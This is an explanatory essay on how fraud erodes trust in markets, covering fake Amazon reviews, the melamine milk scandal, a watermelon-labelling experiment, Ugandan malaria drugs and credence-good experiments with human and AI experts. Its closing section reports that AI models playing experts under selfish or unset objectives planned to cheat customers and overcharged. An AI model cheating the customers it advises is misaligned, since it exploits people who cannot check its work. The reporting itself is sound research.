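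The table is based on the December 2024 draft of the paper and compares each case with a market that has neither fake reviews nor mistrust. Consumer welfare is what purchases are really worth to shoppers, minus what they pay.

| Simulated market | Consumer welfare | Units sold by review buyers | Units sold by honest sellers | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.79% | +27.6% | −2.6% | +0.7% |
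| No fake reviews, mistrustful shoppers | +0.15% | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, mistrustful shoppers | −0.68% | +25.4% | −4.1% | −1.0% |

Almost all of the harm to shoppers comes from misinformation, which leads them to buy products that are much worse than they seem. Mistrust causes smaller mistakes, since a shopper who discounts every rating usually ends up with a product nearly as good as the one they would have chosen. Mistrust also lowers prices, because products look more alike when ratings count for less, so a highly rated seller can't charge as much extra. In the draft, this saving slightly outweighs the mistakes, and mistrust also reduces the harm from fake reviews.

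In the later version of the paper, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) are a little less positive about mistrust, concluding that stronger price competition offsets most, but not all, of the harm it does to shoppers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, fake reviews raise the sales of the sellers who buy them by 27.2 percent and cut honest sellers' sales by 4.4 percent, close to the earlier figures.

The two versions differ more on how fake reviews affect Amazon. In the text of the 2024 draft, the researchers wrote that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it got rid of both fake reviews and mistrust. The draft's table shows the opposite, with Amazon earning about 1 percent less when both are present, and in 2025 the researchers concluded that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform." The draft also gives two figures for the average loss to shoppers, about $0.24 (1 percent of the median price)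 in the introduction and $0.15 in the results. Both are small compared with what shoppers spend.

### A larger loss in an experiment

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) found a much bigger effect by testing fake reviews directly. The researchers asked a representative sample of 10,000 British people to choose one of five products on a site resembling Amazon. All five cost the same, but one was better than the rest and one was worse. Some participants saw fake reviews praising the worst product, which made them more likely to choose a lower-quality product. The researchers estimated the loss at 12 cents for every dollar spent.

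The Amazon estimate is about a tenth of that, partly because it measures something different. In the experiment, every shopper who saw fake reviews saw them on the worst of five products, all at the same price. On Amazon, many shoppers see no fake reviews in their category or would have bought the same product anyway, and honest sellers cut their prices. The experiment is a better guide to how much fake reviews on a bad product harm a shopper who sees them, while the Amazon simulation better estimates the harm to shoppers as a whole.

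Participants who distrusted reviews lost less, which supports Gandhi and colleagues' finding that mistrust protects shoppers from misinformation. Akesson and colleagues also taught some participants about fake reviews, which reduced the harm by 44 percent. But such warnings may not help everyone. Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* models a market in which some buyers don't realize that reviews can be fake. In this model, fake reviews blend in with real ones and remain persuasive, and raising awareness has opposite effects on naive and aware buyers.

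### Why honest sellers stayed

The simulation keeps all honest sellers in the market, so it cannot show whether they would leave. But its results suggest why they stay in reality. Sellers who buy fake reviews make 16.2 percent of sales, up from 12.9 percent without the fakes. This increase of about three percentage points is the closest equivalent to the manipulation share m. It is far below the threshold of 37.5 percent in the worked example, even though the researchers chose categories in which they had already seen sellers buying reviews.

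Good sellers on Amazon could probably also survive a much higher share of manipulators. Honest sellers in the simulation keep about half of their revenue as profit, so a product that sells for 100 costs them roughly 50. If a product's value is proportional to its quality, the average product with bought reviews is worth 64 when an honest one is worth 100. Even a shopper who was certain of getting the worse product would pay 64, which covers an honest seller's cost of 50, so good sellers would never have to leave, however common manipulation became.

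This calculation is rough because it treats the average product as typical, ignores sellers' fixed costs, and relies on profits that the researchers estimated from shoppers' behavior rather than from company accounts. An honest seller with thin margins, or one competing with a dangerous product rather than a disappointing one, could be much worse off. But in the simulation, the price of the median honest product falls by only $0.06, which would put few sellers out of business.

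Shoppers could also afford to keep trying, since the median product whose seller bought reviews cost about $24. Buyers of most household goods soon find out whether they made a mistake. The categories in which sellers bought the most reviews included kitchen goods and tools, which buyers can judge this way, but also health and beauty products, where a buyer may never learn whether a cream or supplement did anything.

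### Amazon's mixed incentives

Amazon receives a share of every sale, so it does not necessarily gain by removing a fake review. The 2024 simulation gives three ways that its revenue could change from the present position, with both fakes and mistrust:

- Amazon removes the fakes and shoppers regain their trust, and its revenue rises by about 1.0 percent.
- Amazon removes the fakes quietly and shoppers remain suspicious, and its revenue falls by about 0.8 percent.
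- Amazon convinces shoppers that reviews are reliable but leaves the fakes in place, and its revenue rises by about 1.7 percent.

The most profitable policy is thus to appear strict. Gandhi and colleagues doubt that this could last, since shoppers would eventually notice that highly rated products disappoint them. They suggest that Amazon would do best to advertise its enforcement and remove only enough fakes to make the claim believable. UCLA Anderson Review describes Amazon's current practice as finding and removing fakes quietly, the policy that costs it the most in the short run. Amazon may deserve credit for this, or it may be considering longer-term effects than the simulation covers.

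Like the company in Peitz and Sobolev's model, Amazon can profit from tolerating some bad advice. But customers in the model know how often the company misleads them, while Amazon's shoppers have only a rough idea of how common fake reviews are and can't see whether that has changed.

In the 2024 simulation, expelling the sellers who buy reviews makes shoppers worse off. Average quality improves, but the remaining sellers face less competition, so they raise their prices by 1.5 percent and earn about 15 percent more. The simulation doesn't account for the possibility that expulsion might deter other sellers from buying reviews, or that new honest sellers might replace the expelled ones.

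### Could fake reviews reveal good products?

Some economists have argued that manipulation need not destroy information. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) considers what happens if better sellers manipulate more than worse ones. Suppose a product with three stars sells 10 units, one with four stars sells 20, and one with five stars sells 50. Buying enough reviews to gain a star costs as much as the profit on 20 sales. This is worthwhile for a seller who deserves four stars and would gain 30 sales, but not for one who deserves three and would gain only 10.

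Shoppers now see one product with three stars and another with five. If they understand what sellers are doing, they know that the second product deserves four, and they still choose correctly. Manipulation has even widened the gap between the ratings, so a few unlucky reviews are less likely to reverse their order. But sellers waste money on fake reviews, because any who stopped buying them would look worse than they are. Dellarocas found that in many settings every seller would be better off if manipulation were impossible.

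The argument depends on each extra star adding more sales than the last. Gandhi and colleagues think this is plausible on Amazon because a high rating also moves a product up the search results. If each star instead added fewer sales than the one before, the worse seller would have more reason to buy reviews, and ratings would become less informative.

On Amazon, however, the sellers who bought reviews mostly had worse products, as both the growth in one-star reviews and the quality estimates of 0.41 and 0.64 indicate. This is partly because cheaply made products have higher margins and so recover the cost of a fake review sooner. Review buyers also started with fewer reviews, a median of 77 compared with 274 for competitors. At the same average rating, one more five-star review raises the average of a product with 77 reviews about three and a half times as much as that of a product with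 274. According to the 2024 draft, only about half of the honest products would recover the cost of a fake review within two years.

The terms of payment also matter. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, sellers could pay for feedback whether or not it was favorable, and better sellers were more likely to do so. Sellers in the Facebook groups pay only for five-star reviews, so they don't need a good product to benefit.

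### The American rule against fake reviews

An FTC rule that took effect on October 21, 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by a company's staff that don't disclose the connection, company-run review sites presented as independent, suppressing negative reviews, and fake followers or views on social media. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

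The penalty is severe compared with the profit. In the 2024 estimates, a typical fake review earned the seller about $43 more than it cost in the first four weeks. A seller who expected to pay the maximum penalty for one fake review in a thousand would face an average penalty of $53 per fake review, which is more than that profit. The rule could therefore deter sellers even if the FTC caught very few fakes, as long as sellers believed it might catch theirs.

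The FTC was slow to start enforcing the rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. According to DLA Piper (2025), it had by then alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, which mainly concerned false promises about earnings. The FTC also decided that an AI company was not responsible for fake reviews written with its software, despite an earlier settlement with that company.

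More cases followed in 2026. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes a proposed settlement in April with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the US Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that did not exist and gave them five-star reviews. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) reports that in October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics. The FTC accuses the company of deceptive review practices and of taking thousands of dollars from victims of sexual blackmail without providing the promised help.

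The clothing retailer Shein agreed in November to the largest payment, $100 million, over allegations that included suppressing negative reviews. The settlement was still a proposal on December 3, according to *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026). The settlement also covers shipping delays, customer service and claims about suppliers, so the amount gives little idea of what suppressing reviews would cost on its own.

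In all of these cases, the companies allegedly deceived customers about more than their reviews. An ordinary humidifier seller who buys 50 reviews on Facebook has seen few sellers like them pay a penalty. The number of cases is small compared with the size of the trade. Gandhi and Hollenbeck used posts in the Facebook groups to estimate, very roughly, that sellers might seek reviews for up to 4.5 million products a year.

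Nobody has shown whether the rule has reduced the number of fake reviews, but researchers outside Amazon can now estimate that number. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, looked for patterns in public data that suggest someone recruited the reviewers together. They estimate that such groups wrote about one in eight of the five-star reviews from verified purchases in 2023, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. These figures predate the rule, so repeating the measurement on later reviews could show whether the rule has worked.

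### When an assistant reads the reviews

Amazon's shoppers knew that sellers buy reviews but could not tell which sellers did, so two of the four conditions for unraveling held. The other two did not, because shoppers could still learn something from ratings, even after discounting them for fakes, and from their own purchases, and honest sellers could survive on slightly lower prices. An AI assistant that reads the reviews and gives the shopper a short answer could change several of these conditions, but no published study seems to measure how fake reviews affect such answers.

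A shopper who sees a 4.6-star rating can adjust for possible fake reviews. Adjusting is harder when an AI assistant says "customers praise its battery life", because the shopper would have to guess how many of those customers were real and how much the assistant had already allowed for fakes. Shoppers who trust the assistant to have checked may not adjust at all. That would bring the market closer to the simulated case of fake reviews and trusting shoppers, which was the worst for consumers.

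Fake reviews on Amazon shifted only about three purchases in a hundred, partly because shoppers see many products and differ in how they weigh price and other details. If an AI assistant names only three products, a few fake reviews may determine which one comes third. Mistrust could also lower prices less than it did on Amazon, where suspicious shoppers pushed prices down by comparing products. Sellers have less reason to cut prices if a shopper sees only the assistant's choice.

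An assistant, however, could detect bought reviews that shoppers in the survey could not. Products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers, and a method that looks for these links identifies such products with 86 percent accuracy. A program can easily compare the histories of thousands of reviewers, which no shopper would do before a purchase, but it needs access to those histories, and Amazon controls most of them. Amazon could build the check into its own assistant, but it would face the same incentives as before, since it earns more from shoppers' trust in the answers than from removing the fake reviews behind them.

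## Contaminated milk and unlabeled watermelons: markets that did lose trust

Star ratings on Amazon stayed useful because shoppers could trust them less and still see which product looked better. But in 2008, buyers of Chinese milk learned that some dairies were selling poisoned milk and had no reliable way to find out which ones, so they stopped buying from many dairies that had done nothing wrong.

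### The melamine scandal

Chinese suppliers watered down milk and then added melamine, a toxic, nitrogen-rich chemical used to make plastic, which raised the protein reading in quality tests. In 2008, about 300,000 people fell ill, 54,000 needed hospital treatment and six babies died, according to Caixin Global's *In a Land of Lactose Intolerance* (2018). Adding melamine resembles planting articles for chatbots to read, because it improved the test result while the milk got worse.

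Sanlu, a dairy company in the northern city of Shijiazhuang, was at the center of the scandal. Government inspectors then tested other companies' products, and Chinese newspapers published a list of 22 firms whose products contained melamine. Inspectors found melamine in 24 of 1,202 batches of liquid milk, according to the trade magazine Dairy Foods.

Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined these inspection reports with customs records of each Chinese firm's exports to compare firms that inspectors had found contaminated, firms they had cleared, and firms they had never tested. After the scandal, the contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84 percent relative to the national trend for the industry. The effect on the other firms was 64 percent as large, so they lost more than half of their export revenue. In the journal version, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022)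 again found sizable losses for uncontaminated firms.

The 84 percent is an average over the five years from 2009 to 2013, so the loss lasted well beyond an initial panic. Some countries banned Chinese dairy products, but the bans explain little of the loss, because the contaminated firms' exports fell almost as far in countries without a ban.

### Why honest dairies lost their buyers too

When buyers can't judge firms one by one, they attach a collective reputation to the whole group, such as a country's dairies. In Akerlof's account, a seller of bad goods harms all sellers, and in the milk case that harm was large because the bad product was dangerous.

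Suppose 2 percent of the products in the worked example are contaminated, the same share that inspectors found in liquid milk. Good sellers then leave if a contaminated product does harm that the buyer would pay 1,400 to undo, which is 14 times what a good product is worth. Scientists quoted by the inspectors thought the contamination levels in liquid milk posed no great danger. But most parents would pay far more than 14 times the value of a tin of formula to avoid poisoning their baby, so an even smaller share of bad tins could drive honest formula makers out.

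Other results support the idea that buyers punished firms they couldn't tell apart. Bai and colleagues found that innocent firms lost less in countries where people were better informed about which firms were involved. Foreign newspapers usually left out the list of contaminated companies that Chinese ones printed, so many foreign buyers knew only that Chinese milk was dangerous. New exporters lost more than established ones, which buyers knew better.

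But being recognizable does not always protect a firm. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) estimated that after Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests was exposed, American buyers valued other German makers' vehicles $2,057 less on average, and those makers' annual sales fell by 34.6 percent. Buyers can easily tell a BMW from a Volkswagen, but they can't see whether BMW cheated too.

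### From suspicion to a lost market

Publicity helps explain why buyers of Chinese milk reacted much more strongly than Amazon's shoppers. The news reached everyone at about the same time and concerned dead children, whereas a shopper who falls for a fake review usually gets a poor humidifier and tells a few people. The broadcast about the Apollo-9 tracker was public too, but the tracker did not exist, so the story had no victims. In a study of the world dairy trade, *The Impact of Media on Trade*, buyers who saw more coverage of the scandal thought less of Chinese milk. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, roughly a market's typical distance from the average, lowered the milk's perceived quality by the equivalent of at least $4. In a simulation based on the same data, consumers in the affected markets were nearly 10 percent worse off.

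Honest dairies also had no credible way to prove that their milk was safe. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms that nobody had tested, perhaps because foreign buyers never heard about the results or didn't believe them.

Buyers in 2008 had some reason to doubt that official approval meant more than it had a few months earlier. Since 2000, the government had exempted certain makers of high-quality products from repeated inspections. China's cabinet abolished the exemption during the scandal.

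### The dairy industry ten years later

Chinese people kept buying milk, but many who could afford foreign milk bought that instead. In BloombergQuint's *China's Lethal Milk Scandal Reverberates a Decade Later*, an analyst estimates that products made and packaged abroad could sell for up to twice the price of domestic ones. Shoppers in Australia and New Zealand cleared supermarket shelves of infant formula and mailed it to Chinese mothers at a profit. Shipping and taste must explain some of the price difference, but Caixin Global reported in 2018 that distrust persisted.

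In terms of the four conditions for unraveling, country of origin gave buyers another source of information about quality. That kept the milk trade as a whole going but hurt honest Chinese producers, who could not join the trusted group.

The domestic industry recovered partly by becoming more concentrated. Another company absorbed Sanlu, and in 2009 a state-owned food group rescued Mengniu, one of the largest dairies, by investing 6.1 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $780 million). According to Sixth Tone, the number of dairy companies fell by almost a quarter between 2008 and 2016. Farms with more than 100 cows grew from less than 20 percent of the total at the time of the scandal to 53 percent nine years later. A large company that produces its own milk has more to lose from a scandal and fewer suppliers who could cause one. Bai and colleagues found that supply chain structure mattered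 for the same reason, especially where many separate firms handled the milk. But nobody has shown how much of the change the scandal caused.

### Sweet melons at the same price as bland ones

Jie Bai, one of the three researchers, also tested what it takes for small sellers to build trust. *Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2025) studied watermelon stalls in the open-air markets of Shijiazhuang, Sanlu's home city. Watermelons are an experience good, like Akerlof's cars, because buyers can't tell whether a melon is sweet until they cut it open. Unlike cars, they are cheap, and families buy them again and again.

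Before the experiment, each stall sold one pile of melons at one price. Bai bought ten melons at random from each of 30 stalls and measured their sweetness in degrees Brix, a scale on which half a degree makes a clear difference to the taste. About 27 percent were sweet, 30 percent tasted plain, and the rest fell in between. Sweetness varied mostly within stalls, so switching sellers would have helped little.

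The sellers knew enough to offer better melons. When Bai asked them to sort their ten melons into a good and a bad pile, they made mistakes, but their good piles were clearly sweeter than average. Shoppers who tried the same test did no better than chance. Shoppers said they would pay 28 percent more, on average, for sweeter melons. Yet 98 percent of households said that no seller in their market was consistently better than the others, and one compared buying a watermelon to buying a lottery ticket.

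Good and bad melons sold at the same price, a pooling outcome, but the market didn't collapse. All the stalls bought from the same wholesale market at similar cost, so none had to leave. The market did lose the benefit of sorting melons by quality, because sellers earned nothing extra for doing it.

### Why a good seller could not just earn a reputation

Bai used households' purchase diaries to estimate why careful sellers didn't soon win regular customers, even though a household eats about one melon a week in summer. In her model, a skilled seller who sorts offers a sweet melon about 62 percent of the time, while an unsorted pile yields one 30 percent of the time. A single sweet melon is therefore weak evidence of a skilled seller, and even a careful seller disappoints a customer about 38 percent of the time.

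How long it takes to convince a customer depends on what the customer believed at first. Bai estimated that shoppers who saw a "premium" sticker on a melon put the chance that the seller was skilled at only 4 percent. Each sweet melon roughly doubles the odds, so such a shopper would need five in a row to think the seller was probably skilled, while one who started at 24 percent would need two. Even a seller who sorts carefully has only about a one in ten chance of selling someone five sweet melons in a row, and at one melon a week, that would take most of the season.

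A seller could shorten this process with a signal that careless sellers would not copy. In Bai's model, a careless seller who used the signal could charge the higher price only until the first bland melon revealed their carelessness. If 30 percent of their melons were sweet, that would take about 1.4 sales on average. To deter copying, the signal must cost more than the careless seller would gain in that time. It would have to cost even more in a real market, where news of a bland melon spreads slowly.

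### Laser cuts and stickers

In the summer of 2014, Bai recruited 60 sellers in 60 different markets. Each agreed to sell a premium pile and an ordinary pile for the first two weeks. The sellers set the prices and chose which melons went in each pile. In some markets, Bai's team used a laser each morning to cut the words "premium watermelon" into the skin of the melons in the premium pile. In others they put on a sticker with the same words, and in the rest they added no label. Both labels were free to the sellers, but the shoppers didn't know that.

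In an earlier survey, 300 other shoppers were willing to pay 23 percent more for a melon with a laser-cut label, but only 4.5 percent more for one with a sticker, and that smaller premium could be due to chance. When asked why they valued the laser label, 78 percent said it was expensive and hard for sellers of bad melons to forge. Forgers had long ago discredited stickers by copying official marks such as "green" and "organic".

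After the two weeks, sellers without labels went back to a single pile, while most sellers with either label kept sorting. The table shows the effects of the two labels. The first two rows compare the melons' sweetness with the market average, and the others compare sellers with a label to sellers without one. A jin is a Chinese unit of about 1.1 pounds.

| | Laser label | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
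| Sweetness of premium pile | +0.9 degrees | +0.2 degrees |
| Sweetness of ordinary pile | +0.1 degrees | −0.3 degrees |
| Price of premium pile, per jin | +0.07 yuan | +0.04 yuan |
| Premium melons sold per day | +62 jin | +50 jin |
| Ordinary melons sold per day | −12 jin | −40 jin |
| Profit from sales | +30–40% | No clear change |

With the laser label, the premium pile was noticeably sweeter and the ordinary pile was no worse than before, so the sellers had found better melons. They reported spending more time searching the wholesale market. The sellers with stickers had mostly moved their worst melons to the ordinary pile. Their premium pile was not measurably sweeter than the average melon in the city, and much of what they sold from it replaced sales of ordinary melons.

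The price rose by only a few percent even with the laser label, so much of the extra profit came from selling more. The estimate is uncertain because the sales comparison involves only about ten sellers per group. Chance alone would produce a profit gap this large 6 to 11 percent of the time, depending on how Bai adjusted for differences between the markets.

The diaries suggest that shoppers didn't buy the laser-cut melons only because they looked interesting. In markets with the laser label, households that had enjoyed their earlier premium melons were much more likely to buy another than households that had not, while in markets with stickers, past experience made no detectable difference. Shoppers who were nearly certain that "premium" meant nothing did not change their minds after a good melon.

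Bai also paid half the sellers in each group a bonus of 100 yuan, about a day's profit, in any week when randomly chosen melons from their premium pile passed a sweetness test. The bonus improved the premium melons under both labels. When Bai stopped paying it after six weeks, sellers with the laser label kept up their quality, while those with stickers lost about two thirds of the improvement.

The laser sellers paid nothing for their label and could have put it on any melon. But shoppers believed the label was costly, and that belief was enough to bring the sellers customers worth keeping, which made honest sorting worthwhile. This probably could not have lasted if shoppers had learned that the label was free. The incentive to sort honestly also did not make every seller a good judge of melons. Laser sellers who had done well in the sorting test offered sweeter premium melons than those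 who had not.

### What happened when the labels went away

Bai's team withdrew the labels in September 2014 and returned the following summer. They found 57 of the 60 sellers, and none was sorting melons by quality.

Laser sellers may have failed to keep the customers they had pleased all summer because shoppers took the laser cut for a large supplier's brand, since all the stalls bought from the same wholesale market. If so, shoppers had learned to trust the label but not the person selling the melons. Small sellers who win customers through an assistant's recommendation could face the same problem, because those customers may return to the assistant rather than to the seller.

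The sellers also hadn't bought a laser themselves. The machine cost about $8,000, and an average seller made a profit of 4,226 yuan, or about $700, in the eight weeks of the experiment. Bai calculates that recovering the cost would take close to 12 years. That figure seems to count the seller's whole profit. Counting only the extra 30 to 40 percent, it would take 30 years or more. The signal had to be expensive for buyers to believe it, so the sellers who needed it couldn't afford it.

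Renting out the machine cheaply would not solve the problem. If a label costs less than the premium it earns, sellers with bland melons will rent the machine too, and shoppers will stop believing the labels. A third party could instead inspect the melons and certify the sweet ones, but it would need a certificate that nobody could forge.

A larger firm can spread the cost over many more melons. Hebei Shuangxing Seed, the agricultural company that invented the laser label and lent Bai the machines, later sold laser-branded watermelons in several Chinese cities. Something similar happened in the dairy industry, where bigger companies replaced small ones after the scandal. The shift to larger firms helps buyers, but a skilled seller with one stall still can't show their skill.

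Shoppers also gained from the laser label. Bai estimates that, over three seasons, the label and the better melons that came with it would leave them 21 percent better off than the sticker would. The estimate depends on a model of how shoppers learn. It also assumes that sellers continue to behave as they did during the experiment, which they would do only if somebody kept supplying the labels.

### Genuine medicine in markets full of fakes

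In Uganda, a new seller increased trust where labels had failed to. For an early version of *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Svensson, Björkman Nyqvist and Yanagizawa-Drott sent undercover shoppers to buy malaria drugs from local shops. They tested the drugs by measuring how the samples scattered light, and found that 37 percent of the shops sold fakes.

The researchers then tested a remedy in a trial covering 99 rural villages in four districts, according to J-PAL's *Displacing Substandard and Counterfeit Antimalarial Drugs in Uganda*. In a random selection of these villages, a non-governmental organization began selling an authentic drug below the market price (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2022, *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*).

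Yanagizawa-Drott reports the effects in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing Market Forces to Fight Fake Drugs*. The share of existing shops that sold fakes fell by 20 percentage points, a drop of more than half if 37 percent had sold them before. Prices fell by 18 percent, and people used 39 percent more malaria medicine. The 2016 version of the study by Björkman-Nyqvist and colleagues reports that some shops that had sold poor drugs closed and others switched to better ones.

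This is Akerlof's process in reverse. People could compare the newcomer's drugs with the local shop's, and a shop that kept selling fakes lost customers. The newcomer was also cheaper, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of its quality and its price. A commercial company might not have entered these villages, since it would have had to sell genuine drugs at a price that fakes had lowered. The researchers measured the shops about a year after the organization arrived, so the trial doesn't show whether the shops would have stayed honest if the organization had left. The watermelon sellers did not keep up their quality once help stopped.

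The improvement was smaller in villages where many people held false beliefs about what causes malaria. Patients who took a malaria drug for some other illness could not tell a good drug from a fake by whether they recovered, so shops in those villages had less reason to change.

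## Experts who know more than their customers, human and AI

People now ask AI assistants whether a rash needs a doctor, which pension fund to choose or whether a boiler needs replacing. The answers can be as hard to judge as the malaria drugs in Uganda. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites consumer reports that 62 to 74 percent of younger Americans use generative AI to manage their money. Such advice is often a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even afterwards. Economists have studied how human experts cheat in these markets and which rules stop them, and have recently begun to run the same tests on AI.

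### Three ways to cheat a customer

A mechanic can cheat a driver in three ways. In undertreatment, the mechanic does too little and the car still doesn't run properly. In overtreatment, the mechanic does more than the car needs, such as replacing an engine that only needed an adjustment. In overcharging, the mechanic makes the adjustment but bills the driver for a new engine. Drivers soon notice undertreatment but seldom notice overtreatment or overcharging.

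Dulleck and Kerschbamer collected evidence that such fraud is common. A survey by the US Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The number of cesarean births also changes with the fees health insurers pay for them. Experts seem to respond to what they are paid, although none of this proves dishonesty in a particular case, and doctors' families may differ from other patients in their health.

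Many familiar arrangements exist to limit these frauds. Warranties discourage undertreatment, and so do medical ethics and the laws behind them. The fixed starting fee of a taxi ride rewards drivers for carrying many passengers rather than taking detours. In some repair trades, published standard times let customers check the hours on a bill. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors do not profit from the drugs they prescribe. An AI assistant that earns a commission on the products it recommends has a conflict of interest similar to that of a doctor who profits from prescriptions.

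### Two rules that can keep experts honest

Two rules matter most in the theory. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert can charge only for that one. Under liability, the expert bears the loss when the product or service fails to solve the customer's problem. The experiments below use a strict form of liability, in which the expert has to solve the problem.

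Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a market can prevent fraud at no cost if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. A second diagnosis must cost so much that customers are in effect committed to being treated where they were first diagnosed. And either verifiability or liability must apply. Most of the contradictory results in earlier research came from models that dropped one of these conditions.

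Verifiability prevents overcharging, and it also removes the reason to undertreat or overtreat if the expert earns the same from every treatment. Liability prevents undertreatment. A liable expert can still overcharge, but has no reason to overtreat, because billing for an expensive treatment without providing it costs less than providing it. Overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert without wasting any, unless the fear of it keeps customers away.

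### The game in numbers

Erlei's experiments use a standard game. Four customers can each choose among four experts, and each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Every expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment before the customers choose. A customer who chooses no expert keeps 1.6.

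If there are no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two prices, p. The treatment works half the time, so the customer expects

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

This is at least 1.6 only if p is 3.4 or less. Prices are whole numbers, so customers enter only if the price is 3 or less. Competing experts therefore charge 3 and earn 1 per customer.

An honest expert loses money at that price, because the right treatment costs 4 on average. Charging more would not help, because customers cannot tell honest experts from cheats and would expect the same poor treatment for more money. Everyone still buys, but only cheats can afford to sell, and half of the possible gains are lost.

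| Rule | Price charged | Treatment given | Customer earns | Expert earns per customer | Total for the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Always cheap | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 for cheap, 7 for expensive | The right one | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | The right one | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Under verifiability, an expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 from either, and has no reason to choose the wrong one. An expert who charges 4 and 7 would earn 2 from the cheap treatment and 1 from the expensive one. A customer who works this out expects to get the cheap treatment and earn 5 − 4 = 1, and so stays away. Customers who work out the expert's incentives can therefore predict from the prices what the expert will do.

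### Markets with 936 students

In their 2011 experiment, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this game for 16 rounds, in groups of four sellers and four customers. They tested every combination of verifiability, liability, competition and reputation. Without competition, the computer assigned each customer to a seller. With reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had met before, but did not know how those sellers had treated anyone else. Sellers and customers who did not trade each kept 1.6.

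The table compares markets that had neither competition nor reputation with markets that had both. Undertreatment is the share of customers with a big problem who got the cheap treatment. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved, so a market with no trade would score zero.

| Rule | Sellers | Customers who bought | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
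| None | Assigned, anonymous | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| None | Chosen, recognizable | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Assigned, anonymous | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability | Chosen, recognizable | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | Assigned, anonymous | 82% | None | 84% |
| Liability | Chosen, recognizable | 98% | None | 96% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference, and adding verifiability didn't help further. Sellers still overcharged in most cases where they could, but this cost customers little because the two prices were usually close. However, customers with assigned sellers paid more under liability, 7.77 on average compared with 7.08 without any rules.

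Verifiability alone, which in theory works just as well, had no effect when customers could not choose their seller. Only about 4 percent of sellers' offers made both treatments equally profitable, and about 95 percent made undertreatment more profitable. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which give the seller profits of 4 and 2. If the seller were honest, these prices would split the gains equally between seller and customer, which may be why they were popular.

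Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought in many more customers, but did not make sellers more honest. Reputation mattered mainly when there were no other safeguards. It raised the share of customers who bought from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but did not change undertreatment. Sellers gained but customers did not, perhaps because being able to recognize a seller made customers too trusting. Reputation works much better in similar experiments with experience goods, where buyers always find out when a seller has cheated.

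In the markets without liability or competition, customers earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have kept by staying away. They learned this slowly, and the number of customers fell steadily over the 16 rounds but was still well above zero at the end. After a treatment that worked, 57 percent of customers bought again in the next round, compared with 32 percent after being undertreated.

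### Why people do better than the theory predicts

With no rules and assigned sellers, the theory predicted no trade. Customers would pay at most 3, which would leave a cheating seller with 1, less than the 1.6 the seller gets for not trading. Nearly half of the customers bought anyway, and about half of those with a big problem received the right treatment. About a quarter of the sellers treated every customer correctly in all 16 rounds, and about as many gave everyone the cheap treatment.

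The theory assumes that everyone cares only about their own money, but most people also care about what others get. Some sellers will give up a little income if the customer gains much more, and others dislike earning more than the customer. With no rules, the theory already predicts the worst outcome, so sellers with these preferences can only improve it.

The same feelings can make verifiability work worse than predicted. Suppose a seller charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, earning 2 from either. A customer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one. A seller who resents earning less than the customer can therefore overtreat to equalize their gains without earning less. When sellers earned the same from either treatment, overtreatment occurred 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent across all prices. Liability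 is less sensitive to sellers' feelings because it prevents undertreatment whatever their motives.

Medicine differs from laboratory experiments in ways that make overtreatment more common. Insurers or governments often set the fees, and some treatments pay better than others. Diagnosis is uncertain, so doctors who fear being sued for undertreatment have a reason to overtreat. Patients worry less about unnecessary treatment when an insurer pays for it.

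### Replacing the experts and customers with AI

Erlei tested whether AI models would show the same restraint as people, and whether customers would trust them. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from 2024. The human participants were Americans recruited online, and each market lasted one round.

In the human market, 66 percent of customers bought from an expert even without rules. Only 15 to 20 percent of experts chose to overcharge, although nothing stopped them. About 30 percent planned to cheat at least one of their four possible customers.

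When AI models played both roles, no customer bought anything in any market without liability. The experts charged too much, and those with no objective or a selfish one planned to cheat. The AI customers predicted this and did not buy. They also avoided experts instructed to maximize the joint income of both sides, which would have treated them correctly, because they could not see those instructions. Under liability, every AI customer bought.

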